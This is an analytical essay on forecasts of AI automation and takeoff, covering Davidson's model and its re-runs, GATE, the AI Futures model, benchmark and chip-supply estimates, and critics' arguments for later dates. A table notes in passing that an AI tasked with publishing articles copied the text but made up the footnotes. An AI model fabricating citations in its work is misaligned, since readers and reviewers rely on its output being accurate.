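Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI in early 2026. He mostly used tools built on 2025 models, so his results are a reasonable guide to what AI could do at the end of 2025. The table splits a 40-hour week like his into tasks. The two hours for publishing come from Ho, and the other hours are illustrative.

| Task | Hours | Result in early 2026 | Could AI do it after a year of effort? |
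|---|---|---|---|
| Interface for a web tool | 4 | worked, with features missing | probably |
| Economic simulation behind the tool | 6 | ran, but gave wrong figures | doubtful |
| Analysing data and writing articles | 14 | easier to rewrite from scratch | doubtful |
| Simple charts | 2 | not tested separately | probably |
| Publishing articles online | 2 | copied the text, made up the footnotes | probably |
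| Planning, interviews and meetings | 12 | not tested | doubtful |

Every hour is paid at the same rate, so each task's share of the week is also its share of pay. None of the tasks Ho tested would have been profitable to hand over at the time, because he would have had to redo or repair the results. But Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, while Davidson allows a year. In that time, Epoch AI could connect its documents directly to its website, so that an agent wouldn't have to click through menus. If AI could do the tasks in the three "probably" rows, it would cover 8 of the 40 hours, or 20 percent.

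Enough chips to help one researcher are easy to find, but the fourth condition requires enough for everyone who does the same tasks. One of those tasks is making simple charts, which people do in nearly every office.

By October 2026, automating simple charts no longer took a year of effort. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. In this example, that moves 5 percent of the week from possible to actual automation. Ho gave AI only a 5 to 10 percent chance of completing each of his three test tasks by the end of 2026.

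A researcher's job is almost entirely digital. If AI could automate only 20 percent of it, even on a generous reading, the average across all cognitive work in 2025 was probably lower.

### The best case on each side

The best argument that AI had reached 20 percent by the end of 2025 is that it had the ability but organisations were slow to use it. GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts on most GDPval tasks, and experienced workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues found most AI outputs usable without edits. Electricity and computers also took decades to spread after they became useful. On this view, AI lacks context mostly because it lacks access to the right files and systems, which a determined firm could provide in a year.

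Combining the earlier figures gives a rough upper estimate:

automatable share = exposed share of pay × share of that work firms could package for AI within a year × labour saved after review

With Arnon's estimate that 40 percent of work is exposed to AI and GPT-5.2's saving of 50 percent, AI reaches 20 percent only if firms could turn all of the exposed work into clear, self-contained tasks like those in GDPval. With Acemoglu's estimate of 20 percent exposed, AI reaches 10 percent at most.

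The opposing case is that firms could prepare only a small part of their cognitive work for AI to do. Much of what an experienced worker knows isn't in any file, and a system that fails unpredictably needs someone to check everything it does. In 2025, AI agents completed under 4 percent of a set of freelance projects, even though the projects came with full instructions and needed little knowledge of the client's business.

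Chips may also have been too scarce. By Epoch AI's count, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equalled about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Running them for a year would cost about $350 billion, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100. If AI did $10 trillion of work as cheaply as GPT-5 attempted GDPval tasks, it would use only $21 billion of that computing. But the Remote Labor Index allowed $50 to $150 of computing for projects worth $633 on average. At those rates, $10 trillion of work would take between $0.8 trillion and $2.4 trillion of computing, two to seven times what the chips could supply in a year. Agents don't always spend their full budgets, but developers also need many of the chips for training.

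Whether AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks by 2025 depends on how much of the exposed work firms could package for it in a year of effort. If they could package nearly all of it, the AI of 2025 was good enough and cheap enough. Otherwise, its GDPval scores apply to only part of the work, and the rest needs long agent runs, which also strain the chip supply.

### Why job figures can't settle the question

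Employment data can't directly show whether AI met Davidson's definition, which concerns the tasks employers could have automated, whether or not they did. If AI had become able to do all bookkeeping on 31 December 2025, employment figures for the next day would not have shown it, because employers would not yet have replaced their bookkeepers.

Jobs can also change for other reasons. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Some of those companies may have been cutting costs anyway, and other companies may have stopped hiring without announcing it. Cheaper work can also increase demand for people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

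The figures become more informative with time. If firms could have profitably automated $10 trillion of work within a year of December 2025, some should have done so by now, and their competitors should be copying them. But few organisations have made automation a priority across all their work, so the absence of such widespread automation is only weak evidence that AI fell short in 2025.

### The answer for 2025 and for December 2026

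The evidence clearly suggests that AI could not have automated 20 percent of cognitive tasks by 2025. The rough formula gives 20 percent only if every exposed task could have been made as tidy as a benchmark question within a year, and the freelance projects and Ho's tests make that very unlikely. If firms could have done this for between a tenth and a half of the exposed work, AI could have automated 2 to 10 percent of cognitive tasks. Even 2 percent is above Davidson's figure for 2023.

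AI probably still won't be able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks by December 2026, but this is much less certain than for 2025. To reach 20 percent with GPT-5.5's score, firms would have to be able to package 82 percent of exposed work. With a model that never lost to an expert, they would have to be able to package 66 percent. Newer agents also handle messy work better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that operate ordinary software may also be able to do work that the older exposure ratings left out.

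People at OpenAI still had to step in on most of the longer tasks that agents completed in 2026, even though no organisation has more reason or skill to make such help unnecessary. Epoch AI's staff would have sent back all of AI's work except simple charts. If firms could package a third to two-thirds of exposed work, applying the formula to GPT-5.5's score gives 8 to 16 percent. By Davidson's definition, takeoff had probably not begun by December 2026, though AI could pass 20 percent well before anyone can confirm it.

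## What later data and later models do to the dates

When Davidson chose a training requirement in 2023, AI could do so little paid work that brains and evolution seemed a better guide than AI's record. By 2025, AI itself provided more evidence. A re-run of the model that year started from the share of AI research that the best systems of late 2024 could automate, and estimated how much more compute it would take to automate the rest. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The lower requirement and newer growth rates together moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2028.

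### Working back from partial automation

The calculation is

requirement = effective compute of the best current systems × 10^(orders of magnitude still to cover)

The re-run bases the first term on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose size and training data are public. Training it took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP if algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2022. The estimate for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is about 10²⁷, but it uses the model's price as a clue to its size.

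The second term depends on how much AI could already do. The author thought the systems of late 2024 could automate between 1 and 10 percent of AI research tasks and settled on 2.5 percent. In METR's tests on research engineering problems, the best of these systems had scored about as well as human researchers who worked for four hours, although people gained much more from extra time. As another check, the author guessed that researchers would pay more for AI's help than $420 a month, about 1 percent of a $500,000 salary. Neither check measures the share of tasks AI could automate. Researchers might pay well for a tool that speeds up all their work a little and takes over none of it.

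Davidson's best guesses put six orders of magnitude of compute between 1 and 100 percent automation. At 2.5 percent, AI has covered part of that gap, but how much depends on how the automated share rises with compute. If each doubling of the share takes the same number of orders of magnitude, 4.8 remain and the requirement for full automation is 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. If straight lines join Davidson's points at 1, 20 and 100 percent, 5.8 remain and the requirement is 7 × 10³² FLOP. The re-run's figure lies between these two requirements.

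The table repeats the calculation with the re-run's other values for the two guesses. Where the curves disagree, it gives both results.

| Share of tasks AI could do in late 2024 | 4.5 orders from 1 to 100 percent | 6 orders | 8 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 × 10³¹ | 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 2.5 percent | 4 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³¹ to 7 × 10³² | 3 × 10³³ to 6 × 10³⁴ |
| 10 percent | 2 × 10²⁹ to 6 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ to 10³² | 10³¹ to 5 × 10³³ |

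The results span almost six orders of magnitude, which is more than five years of growth at the re-run's rate of 12-fold a year, so a requirement of 2 × 10³² is also a rough guess. The case for a requirement below Davidson's median of 10³⁶ is much stronger than the case for any particular value. Every figure in the table is below that median, and to reach it from a starting point of 1 percent, the distance to full automation would have to be nine orders of magnitude.

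The re-run also takes a gap that Davidson estimated for the whole economy and applies it to a share of research tasks, which he expected AI to automate sooner. If AI in late 2024 could do 2.5 percent of research tasks but only 1 percent of all cognitive work, the requirement rises to 10³³.

In Davidson's simulation, a wider gap brings full automation sooner. In the re-run's calculation, a wider gap delays it, because the calculation fixes the starting point instead of the requirement for full automation. At 12-fold annual growth, each extra order of magnitude in the gap adds about 11 months.

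### What each change does to the date

The author put the two changes into the interactive model separately and then together:

| Change | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The change to growth rates is better supported because it uses measured trends in compute and algorithms. To match those trends, the author set the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run to grow 2.5-fold a year and research inputs for algorithms to grow 2.4-fold. The returns to research stayed at Davidson's 1.25 because 2.4^1.25 is about 3, which matches the observed threefold yearly gain in efficiency. World spending on chips also kept its old growth rate. Later data showed that rate to be too low, but raising it after wake-up from 19 to 40 percent a year shortens takeoff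 by only about four months.

The combined date can be checked by hand. Going from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³² is an increase of 5.3 orders of magnitude, which at 12-fold a year (1.08 orders) takes 4.9 years and ends in late 2029. AI's own help with research therefore saves only about a year, and the author similarly puts the saving at one to two years. In Davidson's original central case, it saved about six years. Because the requirement is so much closer, the date depends mostly on how far compute must grow and how fast it grows, and much less on the feedback loops that Davidson added to Bio Anchors.

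The loops still dominate what happens afterwards. In the updated simulation, effective compute in the largest run grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, and three-quarters of those orders of magnitude come after it. FLOP per dollar rises by about four orders of magnitude over the same period, which is hard to believe because a new chip design takes a year to reach production. The simulation also appears to retrain the largest model continuously and instantly, a problem the author points out. These faults affect the date of full automation less than the speed of what follows.

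### Three scenarios against events

The author also wrote three year-by-year scenarios, based on spreadsheets that leave out AI's help with research until the last year or so.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks AI could automate in late 2024 | 10 percent | 2.5 percent | 1 percent |
| Orders of magnitude from 1 to 100 percent | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth of physical compute | stays at about 4-fold a year | slows to 2.5-fold | slows to 1.5-fold |
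| Research tasks automatable by end of 2025 | over a third | 10 percent | not given |
| By end of 2026 | all | over 20 percent | not given |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027 to 2028 | about 2035 |

The aggressive scenario's main prediction has failed. As of December 2026, AI still can't do all AI research, let alone all cognitive work. One of the scenario's warning signs, papers in mathematics and computer science in which AI had done most of the research, did appear when AI proved famous open theorems in 2026. But progress in mathematics was a poor guide to how soon AI would do everything else.

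The failure also bears on the table of requirements. By the re-run's accounting, two years of growth at 12-fold a year would have brought the largest runs to about 1.4 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP by the end of 2026, just short of the table's lowest entry. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, the largest runs would have passed 2 × 10³⁰, and the lowest entries would already be wrong.

The central scenario has done better. In it, leading AI companies' revenue rose 3- to 10-fold in 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a newer forecasting model, cites growth of about 4.1-fold a year. For 2026 the scenario included a surge of investment, AI that wrote strong first drafts for people to refine, and mass layoffs in some industries. Investment did surge. The part about first drafts also fits Epoch AI's tests, in which AI's work met most of the requirements but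 was rarely good enough to use unchanged. The US job cuts that companies attributed to AI only weakly match the scenario's mass layoffs.

It is harder to judge whether AI could automate 20 percent of research tasks by the end of 2026. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the newer model, cited a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI was making research labour 1.7 times as productive. In Davidson's task formula, a gain of that size corresponds to automating from 16 percent of tasks, if unlimited copies of the AI are available, to 41 percent, if AI only matches the people it replaces. Cotra's later estimate for Anthropic would imply a far higher share. But the formula doesn't cover AI that only assists people, so these figures show only that 20 percent is plausible.

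The central scenario's next milestone is much more demanding, with AI better than people by the end of 2027 at nearly every cognitive task that takes them less than a week. In July 2026, the best agent scored 16 percent on the Remote Labor Index, far below that level, even though half of the projects had taken people 11.5 hours or less.

Spending on AI has already exceeded what the conservative scenario assumed. In that scenario, an "AI winter", each leading company spends at most a few billion dollars a year on training hardware, and the data centres for the AI of 2035 cost about $15 billion. Anthropic alone now spends far more than that on compute each year, though only part of it is for training. The scenario's requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP could still be right, in which case growth of 12-fold a year would reach it around 2032, even without help from AI. That rate may not last until then. The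 author expected energy supply to become a serious constraint for training runs of about 10²⁹ physical FLOP, and data at about 10³⁰.

### Five arguments for later dates

In late 2023, a critic of Davidson's report gave five independent reasons to expect full automation later than the model predicted. Davidson replied to most of them.

The first concerned data, which the model leaves out. The critic expected AI-written text to pollute the web, and copyright suits, unions and publishers to restrict what developers could use. Training a model on its own output resembles photographing a photograph. If each copy keeps 90 percent of the detail, less than half is left after seven copies. The critic also cited an estimate that high-quality text might run out by 2026. Davidson agreed with the direction of the argument but thought that AI-generated data could end up better than random web text. Later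 developments favour his reply, because better data seems to have driven much of the progress in pretraining. The worry is more serious for work that leaves few records, such as work that depends on an experienced employee's unwritten knowledge.

The critic's second argument was that more compute would not give models like those of 2020 common sense. Such models failed when a situation differed from their training data. In November 2023, the best program solved 31 percent of a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, while people averaged 84 percent. Davidson answered that many such failures become less severe with scale, because a model has to understand causes to predict unfamiliar text well. He conceded that full automation might need new ideas, for example about memory, and that waiting for them could delay it significantly.

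AI that proves open theorems can reason beyond the examples it has seen, so the broad version of this argument is wrong. But the critic's narrower point that firms won't hand over critical work to a system that fails unpredictably in rare cases still holds. It matters for the last part of the gap between partial and full automation, where reliability may take years to improve.

The third argument was about economic growth. Suppose a bank pays a trader $100,000 a year to bring in $150,000, and a program could bring in $140,000 for almost nothing. The bank keeps $50,000 from the trader's work and would keep nearly $140,000 from the program's, so it switches. Davidson's formula assumes that AI produces at least as much as the people it replaces, but here it produces less. Total output still rises if the trader produces more than $10,000 in another job, but the critic doubted that displaced workers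 would find equally productive jobs.

Davidson accepted that his assumptions about GDP were "aggressive and unrealistic" but thought they hardly affected the dates. He argued that the fraction of output invested in AI matters more, unless slow growth delays wake-up. This reply has held up well, because investors haven't waited for the benefit to appear in GDP.

The critic also argued that the model underestimates how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. By default, the model raises research input to the power 0.7 before adding it to the total. The critic cited a study of machine learning research that put the exponent between 0.02 and 0.13. Setting the exponent to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the best-guess inputs, but by only about two years with the aggressive ones.

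Such a low exponent is hard to reconcile with recent progress. With research inputs growing 2.4-fold a year and returns of 1.25, algorithms would improve by only 12 percent a year in the long run, whereas the observed rate is threefold a year. The default exponent of 0.7 gives 2.2-fold. Davidson also noted that spending figures exaggerate the problem, because salaries rise when a field expands, and that new recruits tend to be weaker than existing researchers, which wouldn't be true of AI copies.

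Copies can also avoid crowding by running faster. If an exponent of 0.1 applies to the number of researchers, then:

- 100 AIs at normal speed do 100^0.1, or 1.6 times, the research of one.
- 10 AIs at ten times the speed do 10 × 10^0.1, or 12.6 times.
- One AI at a hundred times the speed does 100 times.

A severe penalty would therefore hold back human research more than AI research, and the arrival of AGI would speed up research more. This holds only to the extent that chips can run a single copy of the AI faster and experiments can keep pace.

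The critic's last argument was that China might invade Taiwan, home of TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The critic estimated that losing TSMC would set progress back by 20 months, the time rivals would need to catch up technically. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 40 percent chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an expected delay of eight months, or less if full automation is likely to come well before 2035. But 20 months could be too short, because rivals would also have to build many factories to replace TSMC's volume. The argument mainly adds a chance of a long delay and does less to change the central date.

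Together, the five arguments justify a longer tail of late dates. But they don't offset the re-run's faster growth and lower requirement, which together moved the date more than 11 years earlier.

### Investment as a choice

Epoch AI's successor to the Full Takeoff Model, *GATE*, appeared in March 2025. It keeps the central mechanism, in which effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do, and users can set how much compute full automation requires. The main change is that an imaginary planner sets investment, deciding each year how much the world consumes and how much it puts into chips, research and other equipment in order to maximize the total value of consumption over time.

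The planner needs no wake-up threshold because, if it knows that AI will eventually do most work, it starts investing before AI can do much, at a pace limited by the cost of expanding production quickly. This is closer to how investors have behaved since 2023. Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought it showed better than earlier models how the money earned from automation pays for more chip factories.

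A planner that knows the future is unrealistic in the opposite direction from Davidson's threshold, because real investors don't know the training requirement. GATE therefore has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how much compute automation takes and learns from what happens. This uncertainty would normally make investment more cautious. In another setting, the planner ignores some of the wider benefits of research and so spends too little.

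*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE, with its median inputs, predicts AGI in 2034, six years earlier than the 2040 predicted by Davidson's interactive version. The earlier date isn't independent evidence about the training-compute requirement, because both models estimate it with the same method as Bio Anchors. Like Davidson's model, GATE has no input for data, treats algorithmic progress as equally useful at every scale, and never adds new tasks to its list.

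### Measured capabilities instead of brains

The AI Futures Project moved further from the brain-based requirement. Its December 2025 model still uses effective compute and still has a level that AI must reach. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that test results have become better evidence about that level than comparisons with the human brain, though it credits the older method with a surprisingly good track record.

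The model replaces the gap between 20 and 100 percent of all tasks with a series of milestones inside an AI company. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is AI that also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model then follows AI as it improves itself up to superintelligence. It leaves out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy, which Davidson included.

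The original version dated the first milestone by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the length of task an Automated Coder could complete, which was a guess. With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the median date was late 2030. Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032, mainly because he allowed for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. Both dates are for automating coding, so they aren't directly comparable with Davidson's dates for automating all cognitive work, which would come later.

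The forecasts have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The mid-2026 update made them slightly earlier again. It also changed how the model sets the requirement, because nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would mean coding was fully automated.

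The method its developers now prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

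| Uplift in mid-2026 | Doublings to reach 20 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | 2.7 | 13 months |

The dates are not very sensitive to the starting point. The highest and lowest estimates of uplift minus one differ by a factor of 75, but the resulting dates differ by only two and a half years. The doubling time matters more, since raising it from five months to ten doubles every entry in the last column. The five-month figure draws on Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Those surveys are weak evidence of a trend because the 1.25 is a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the 4 is a different kind of average.

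In the re-run, the forecaster had to guess the current level of automation and the whole remaining gap, whereas the uplift method derives the gap from the current level and its rate of change. At 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, 21 months corresponds to 1.9 orders of magnitude, and at 50-fold growth, to three. Davidson's gap of four orders is wider, as it should be, because it covers all cognitive work and not just programming.

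A third method, based on the leading AI company's revenue, gave a similar date to the other two. Kokotajlo took some encouragement from the agreement, but it is weaker support than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. A separate comparison found that events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the group's scenario *AI 2027*. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

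The update simulates the training runs that developers need before they can use better algorithms. The Full Takeoff Model leaves out this delay, and including it slows takeoff somewhat. The update's forecasts also now assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows, without deliberate pauses.

The interactive version now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute, partly because the AI Futures Project finds the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Effective compute still underlies the index in the model, which assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.
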